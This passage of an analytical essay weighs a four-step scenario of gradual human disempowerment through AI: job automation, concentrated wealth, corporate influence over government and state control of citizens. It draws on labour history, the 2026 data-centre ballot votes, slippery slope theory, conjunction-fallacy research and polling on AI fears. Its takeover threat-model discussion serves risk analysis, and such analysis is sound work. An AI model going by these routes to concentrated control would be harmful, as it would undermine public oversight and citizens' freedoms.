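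Jedlička is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural opposition, but expect these to delay the problem rather than solve it. They say very little, however, about who would organise resistance or what would happen if it grew. Jedlička concedes that society could follow the gradual path for years before unrest erupted, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. So they disagree mostly about whether resistance works.

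### Machine breakers and later reformers

The Luddites were English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death. The authorities hanged 17 men after trials in York in January 1813, and the textile industry kept mechanising.

In 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. Courts sent about 500 of these "Swing" rioters to Australia, and 19 people were hanged. The riots may still have had some effect. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years.

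The riots also affected the 1831 election. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. The following year, the Great Reform Act gave more men the vote. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884, but their violence had helped frighten the elite into sharing power, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts.

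Later labour movements won more. In 1847, Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile factories to ten hours, and in 1871 it gave trade unions legal protection. These laws didn't stop mechanisation, but they changed who benefited from it. Workers gained lasting influence over employers and the state, which matters more for the four-step story than saving a particular job from machines.

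This history supports Jedlička's claim that people don't accept disruption quietly. But about 60 years passed between the first Luddite attacks and the 1871 law, so the reforms came too late for the people who had broken the machines. Factories and farms also still needed workers throughout those years. If a movement against AI took as long to succeed, its members might no longer have any work to withhold.

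### The Hollywood writers' strike

In May 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers in the United States began a 148-day strike, partly over AI. Under the contract they won, studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, and must tell writers when material they receive comes from AI. Studios can still use AI, and the contract left open whether they could train it on writers' scripts.

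The strike directly affected the first step of the story. It succeeded because studios couldn't produce enough new scripts without the writers, and because actors joined the picket lines with their own strike in July. The writers also already had a union, a great advantage over the graduates firms have stopped hiring, who can't strike because they don't have the jobs.

The limits also lasted only as long as the contract, which ran until May 2026, so the writers have to defend them in each round of bargaining. If AI scripts become good enough to fill the schedules during a strike, the writers will have less bargaining power. The strike shows that workers can control how employers introduce AI while employers still need their work, but it provides no evidence about the later steps.

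### Votes against data centres

The largest show of public resistance so far came in the US elections of 3 November 2026. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) put the overall vote against data centres at 77 percent and found that citizens, not officials, had proposed more than half of the measures.

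Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counted 13 states where data centres were on the ballot. In Ohio, ten cities and villages all voted to change their charters to keep out the largest ones. The next governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction. In Georgia, Democrats also took control of the commission that regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. Ruddock adds that a single issue rarely decides a statewide election, so data centres were only one of the reasons these candidates won.

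The votes show that the public was not passive, and the opposition crossed party lines. But voters were mostly not objecting to the four-step story. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists their concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. Mahoney also reports anger about pollution. People noticed the data centres because they are huge buildings near their homes that may raise their bills. They have no building site to protest against when a firm quietly stops hiring beginners or a government agency buys location data.

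Blocking data centre construction does affect AI as a whole, because companies need computing power to train models and replace workers. If enough places refuse, progress could slow. But a company can build in another town or country and serve the same customers from there. Scarcity also raises the value of existing data centres, which could help today's largest companies against newcomers. The restrictions would hardly limit surveillance, because a government could read its citizens' messages with a small fraction of the computing power that AI companies use.

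Voters rarely get such a direct choice about AI. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that a Stanford study had found the public had little say. People could vote on land and electricity, but not on whether the government should replace officials with AI or who should own the profits.

### Why resistance might fail

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of whether people would notice the slide and stop it. They answered "not necessarily", for two main reasons.

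One difficulty is that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Suppose voters want the state to protect jobs. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend. Protest could get harder at the same time if police use AI to identify the organisers, as they already seem to do in China.

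The 2026 midterms are some evidence that people would resist a gradual slide. The AI industry's spending had little effect on the results, and voters rejected some data centres even where supporters had advertised heavily.

The other reason is that companies and countries that hold back fall behind their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence. They therefore think limits on AI will mostly be temporary unless countries agree on them.

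The strength of this argument depends on how much restricting AI slows economic growth. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One restricts AI and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other grows by 5 percent. After 25 years, the second economy is about twice as large, and the first country's government may feel it has to copy the second. But if the restrictions reduce growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the gap after 25 years is about 2.5 percent, which few voters would notice.

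Britain limited factory hours in the 19th century and remained a leading industrial power for decades, so competition does not always punish restraint. But those laws only made labour somewhat more expensive, and a country that refused to let machines replace people at all might pay much more. Kulveit and colleagues also write that costlier limits give people more reason to get around them. Inspecting military AI for hidden loyalties, for example, should be easier to sustain than keeping humans in most jobs.

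### When one small step makes the next more likely

Critics often dismiss scenarios like this one as slippery slope arguments, in which someone opposes a harmless first step by predicting a terrible last one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh takes such arguments seriously but asks how the first step would lead to the last. He defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision someone might like makes it noticeably more likely that others will later make a decision that person opposes. This can happen even when the two decisions are clearly different, because others may not care about the difference.

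The first step can lower the cost of the second. Volokh illustrates this with a vote on street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters oppose all cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want face recognition too. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30 percent of people think they cost too much. The votes would go like this:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
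| Buy cameras without face recognition | 56% |
| Buy cameras with face recognition from the start | 42% |
| Add face recognition at no extra cost once the cameras are up | 60% |

Voters would reject face recognition if someone proposed it at the start, but they would accept it if simple cameras came first, even though nobody had changed their mind about privacy. The people who wanted only simple cameras would have helped bring about the face recognition they feared.

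This mechanism could help explain how influence over government leads to control of citizens. A government that wants to detect benefit fraud might pay to combine tax, bank and travel records and have AI search them. It could then search the same records for its critics at little extra cost. The danger exists even if everyone who voted for the fraud system had good intentions. Volokh suggests legal limits on the second step, which would also make the first safer to support. Such limits protect people only as long as courts can enforce them.

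A decision can also change attitudes. Many people have no time to study a question, so they assume that whatever the law allows is probably right. They may also remember the reason for a law as broader than it was. If cameras photograph drivers who run red lights, people could conclude that the state may photograph lawbreakers, or that it may record everyone in public. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when a subject seems complicated, people trust the institutions involved and few already have firm opinions.

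In the AI scenario, public attitudes matter most when officials start to hand over decisions. If an AI system drafts rulings on welfare claims for several years without a scandal, people may come to see it as normal for AI to make the rulings, and later to advise on policing or set policy. AI is also complicated enough for people to defer to experts. But many Americans now have strong feelings about AI, at least when it appears in their own neighborhoods, and this should make them slower to accept each expansion of its role.

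Political power can shift as well. Volokh imagines a legislature that legalises marijuana but bans advertising for it. The new industry then has money, employees and customers, and can lobby to end the ban. AI companies already use their wealth to seek political influence by funding super PACs. If enough people came to depend on AI for their income, Jedlička's bloc of "AI-loyalists" would add millions of votes to the companies' money.

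A group can also lose power simply by shrinking. In another of Volokh's examples, half of voters own guns. If 80 percent of owners and 25 percent of non-owners oppose a handgun ban, 52.5 percent of all voters oppose it. If gun ownership then falls to 40 percent of voters, opposition drops to 47 percent, although neither group's views have changed. Automation could weaken trade unions in the same way. But workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and they may dislike AI more than before, so job losses could strengthen an anti-AI party even as they weaken strikes.

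Momentum can help the opposition too, because lawmakers often judge a movement's strength by whether it has won recently. Volokh quotes a history of Prohibition which found that the repeal of one New York law in 1923 encouraged opponents of the alcohol ban everywhere. The data-centre votes could have a similar effect by making the AI industry look beatable.

None of these mechanisms explains why automation would make AI companies rich, because employers replace workers one firm at a time, without a public vote. The case for a gradual slide is stronger in the later steps, where governments and voters make a series of decisions.

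Volokh also explains why people might let small changes pass even if they notice them. Most people are busy, and anyone who fights a minor measure can look petty or extreme. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that visible crises would also use up the attention and staff that governments need for slow problems. In Sahoo's simulations, people lose the ability to recover control within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

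### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies in the paper's sense. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species that people may be unable to control. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, notes that this argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

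They argue that people have time because an invention's effects lag behind the invention. Narayanan describes the stages in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as language models, and companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Some people start to use the products for simple jobs, and later people adapt what they do to take full advantage of them. A model can therefore improve greatly in a year while most workplaces hardly change.

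Progress in 2026 has tested this view. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which some people had expected to make software engineers obsolete. Narayanan replies that companies still need engineers, that they release software only moderately faster, and that it isn't clear users are better off. He expects people to keep doing work that is hard to define as a separate task, and thinks this human bottleneck helps them stay in control.

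The low share of US businesses that use AI also supports him. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities do. But they write that adapting will require dramatic changes to institutions, so they don't think society can simply wait.

AI companies are the most important exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model in their own research long before most customers have reorganised their work. If AI began to design its successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement, its abilities might grow too quickly for anyone to adapt. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that this could make the normal-technology view wrong, though he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly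 put everyone out of work. Elsewhere he suggests that governments should regulate fully automated AI research directly.

Governments can also move faster than the wider economy, as Hangzhou did when it adopted DeepSeek and the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. A state could automate its surveillance while most offices were still experimenting with chatbots, so slow adoption protects people more against mass unemployment than against political control.

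*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it, though it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035. Earlier machines left people with other work that employers needed, and that work gave them the power to demand reforms. British workers took about 60 years to get from the first Luddite attacks to legal trade unions. If AI takes 30 years to spread, people will have about half that time, and their bargaining power may be shrinking throughout.

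## Do step-by-step stories inform people or mislead them?

People can use that time well only if they have a roughly accurate idea of the danger, and more of them will get that idea from stories than from economic models. A story makes a long process easy to follow, but it can also make the process seem more likely than it is, for reasons psychologists studied long before most people worried about AI.

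### Why detail persuades

Two things can't happen together more often than either one happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and show how easily people break it. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the longer description sounds more like Linda.

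A plausible cause can have the same effect. In 1982, one group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Another group estimated the chance that a California earthquake would cause such a flood. The estimates averaged 2.2 percent for any such flood and 3.1 percent for one caused by an earthquake, although the first includes the second.

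Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union an average chance of 0.14 percent. Another group gave an average of 0.47 percent to such a break happening together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

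More charitably, the mention of Poland may have reminded forecasters of a danger they had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. A story about AI can likewise inform people by showing them a route to disaster they hadn't considered. But a reminder can't explain another of the experiments, in which students saw two statements together about a man picked at random. Fifty-eight percent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 percent when the statement combined one man's heart attack with another man's age, so much of the error came from the apparent link between age and illness.

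Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the other students did. Asking students to explain the result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, imagining a good or bad season for a football team changed whether students expected it to be invited to a major end-of-season game, but not how many games they expected it to win.

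Scenarios such as Hadshar's and Citrini's describe events vividly and give a cause for each one. Details such as a government council with nine seats or an unemployment rate of 10.2 percent make the future easier to imagine, but each one also has to come true for the scenario to be right.

### What a chain of steps is worth

Suppose a story has five steps: the four steps from job automation to state control, and a fifth in which the control becomes permanent. If each has a 70 percent chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the chance of the whole story is:

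0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

A reader can find every step of a scenario likely and still be wrong to expect the ending. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the ending has a 59 percent chance, and at 50 percent per step the chance falls to 3 percent. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the steps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points out that there is little data even on which scenarios AI experts find most plausible.

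A story can be improbable even when its outcome is not, because the same ending could come about in other ways, such as a coup. Suppose there are three other routes, each with a 10 percent chance, and that all four routes are independent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.83 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 61 percent. That leaves a 39 percent chance of permanent control, more than twice the story's 17 percent.

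The routes probably aren't independent, because most of them depend on very capable AI. If there is a 50 percent chance that such AI is never built, and no route works without it, the total probability falls from 39 to 33 percent even though each route is as likely as before.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge risks by imagining scenarios tend to think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who hears only the four-step story may therefore overestimate how likely it is, and also underestimate the overall danger because they overlook the other ways harm could happen.

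People can also make the opposite mistake by splitting an event into so many steps that it looks almost impossible. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive and assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove a probability wrong, but a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the next should rise.

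Caution also leads people to underestimate an event's probability, since many hesitate to call anything 95 percent likely. If an event needs ten steps that each have a 95 percent chance, it will happen about 60 percent of the time. Someone who gives each step 80 percent will estimate the event's chance at 11 percent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He assigned six premises probabilities between 40 and 95 percent and multiplied them to get about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later his estimate was above 10 percent. Raising each of six numbers by an eighth doubles their product, so such estimates are much less precise than they look.

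### What people fear

Many Americans are worried about AI, and most already expect the first step in these scenarios, which is job loss. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Question wording affects these numbers, but Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

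People worry less about their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers thought technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

The political part of the story may frighten people more. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's annual ranking of Americans' fears, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25. Corrupt government officials came first, as they usually do. "Harming the political process" could mean fake videos as easily as corporate influence, so the ranking doesn't show that people believe the third step of the story.

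The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. A story about people misusing AI has an advantage over one about AI acting on its own, because it matches the more common concern.

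### Which messages reach people

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Lance Ulanoff, for example, argued in TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026) that such talk had "monopolized public discourse" and pushed aside ordinary worries about jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or read nothing. Those who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The items didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate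 harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which remained the greater worry.

One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't appear again in the larger third experiment. The study also measured only what people thought just after reading, so extinction stories could still take up newspaper space or lawmakers' time.

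Almost nobody has compared gradual stories with other accounts of AI risk. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One told a story of gradual loss of control, and the others covered expert opinion, the way AI can follow goals too literally, and an analogy about superintelligence. The gradual story raised concern the most, with an average score of 1.88 compared with 1.24 for the text about goals. But if all four texts had the same effect, differences this large would still arise by chance about 18 percent of the time in a sample this small. Participants also rated their own change of mind, and none of the texts was clearly a story of sudden takeover. The study is a reason to run a larger one, but it is weak evidence that gradual stories raise more concern.

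The evidence about which subjects people find compelling is better than the evidence about how stories affect them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

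These results only partly support using the four-step story. Messages about inequality, the subject of its second step, also did badly. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so a story that begins with layoffs may hold their attention without leading them to think about power. The test took place in October 2025, and fear of extinction has since become more political. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals worried about this in September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share among conservatives hardly changed.

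AI can now tailor these stories to the reader. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing, with an AI's help, about how a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. In both cases, the risk felt closer to them than to people who read a story written by experts. Support for action rose clearly for satellite security but only slightly for science funding. The same method could spread a false alarm just as well, because a risk can feel close without being likely.

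### Arguments for and against the four-step story

The best argument for the story is that it doesn't require a hostile machine and begins with things people already know, such as layoffs, rich companies and lobbying. *How to discuss AI Risks*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives related advice, saying that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life. Breaking the danger into steps also shows people where they could intervene, which a prediction of sudden doom doesn't.

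But listeners may conclude that only this path is dangerous. In the worked example, a country that made the five-step story impossible would still face a 27 percent chance of the same ending by other routes. It might protect jobs and break up the largest companies but never inspect its military AI. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had a similar worry about Tegmark's book. The expert said that wonderful stories make the subject easy to talk about, but the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

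A weak step can also discredit the rest. Suppose someone adds the stock market shortcut, and it has a 5 percent chance of working. The chance of the full story drops from 17 percent to less than 1 percent. Listeners who know finance will notice that step first and may dismiss everything after it, even though the danger is almost the same with or without it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which criticizes predictions of sudden takeover, treats two well-known predictions of doom as a chain of steps from rapid self-improvement to superintelligence to deadly misalignment. This is a fair way to test a prediction that needs every step, but it works less well against a story that its author offers as one example among many.

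### Is it a moral panic?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) describes worries about AI as a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all caused similar panics. He divides the people who spread the panic into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who profit from the resulting rules. The names come from Prohibition, when smugglers gained from a ban that religious campaigners had demanded.

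Andreessen also disputes the story's first two steps, arguing that automation creates new work and that a technology's owners earn most by selling it to as many people as possible. History so far supports both claims, though neither is certain to hold if AI can do nearly everything.

Some recent evidence fits his idea of contagion. Liberals and conservatives have moved far apart on the risk of extinction in three years, which probably would not have happened if people judged that risk only by the technology. Marketplace also reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. That could be because familiarity calms people, or because worried people avoid AI.

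But how a belief spreads doesn't determine whether it is true, and Andreessen concedes that a moral panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. People were right that cars were dangerous. Road crashes still kill more than a million people a year, and far more would die without speed limits, driving tests and seat belts, which exist because people took the danger seriously.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to a *Nature* editorial that called stories of existential risk fearmongering. It argues more generally that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely. The principle needs a limit because people can imagine endless disasters, so a story should have some evidence for its steps before people spend time on it.

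The accusation about motives also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI and who is a major donor to the super PAC that wants light regulation. The technology newsletter Disconnect pointed out that his firm had promoted cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. None of this shows that he is wrong, just as a safety researcher's salary doesn't show that AI is safe.

In his essay, he also reassures readers that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology. This addresses stories about machines with their own aims, but in the four-step story the danger comes from the people who own and control AI.

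### How to tell such a story

Counting cases helps people reason about chains of events. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent wrongly gave a higher answer to the second question. When they asked how many men out of 100, 25 percent still made this mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when questions use counts. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but doesn't think it overturns the original findings.

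An author could therefore ask readers to picture 100 possible futures. If each step has a 70 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, AI takes over most paid work in 70 of them. A few companies keep the gains in 49, gain decisive influence over government in 34, and share in the control of citizens in 24. That control becomes permanent in 17. Readers can see in how many futures the scenario stops at each step, and can substitute their own probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* suggests a simpler habit for reading any forecast, which is to be wary of the word "and".

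Telling several stories makes it harder to mistake one path for the whole danger. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or many control it. Each has two endings, making ten possible futures. A writer with room for only one story can at least say which steps the ending depends on and which only add detail.

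Authors should also explain their probabilities and say when they are guessing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that when AI researchers give a 10 percent chance of doom, they may mean only that they are very unsure. The public hears a safety warning, as if an aircraft maker had announced that one in ten of its new planes would crash.

The Center for AI Safety recommends using real incidents, admitting uncertainty and leaving people some hope. These practices mostly help both accuracy and persuasion, but the two can conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid cases of present harm regardless of how common the harm is, though they acknowledge that such cases lead people to overestimate its frequency. Jobs are their most effective subject, but the evidence for widespread job losses is still weak. If campaigners predict mass unemployment and it doesn't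 happen, people may stop listening to warnings about surveillance and concentrated power, which could develop even without mass unemployment.
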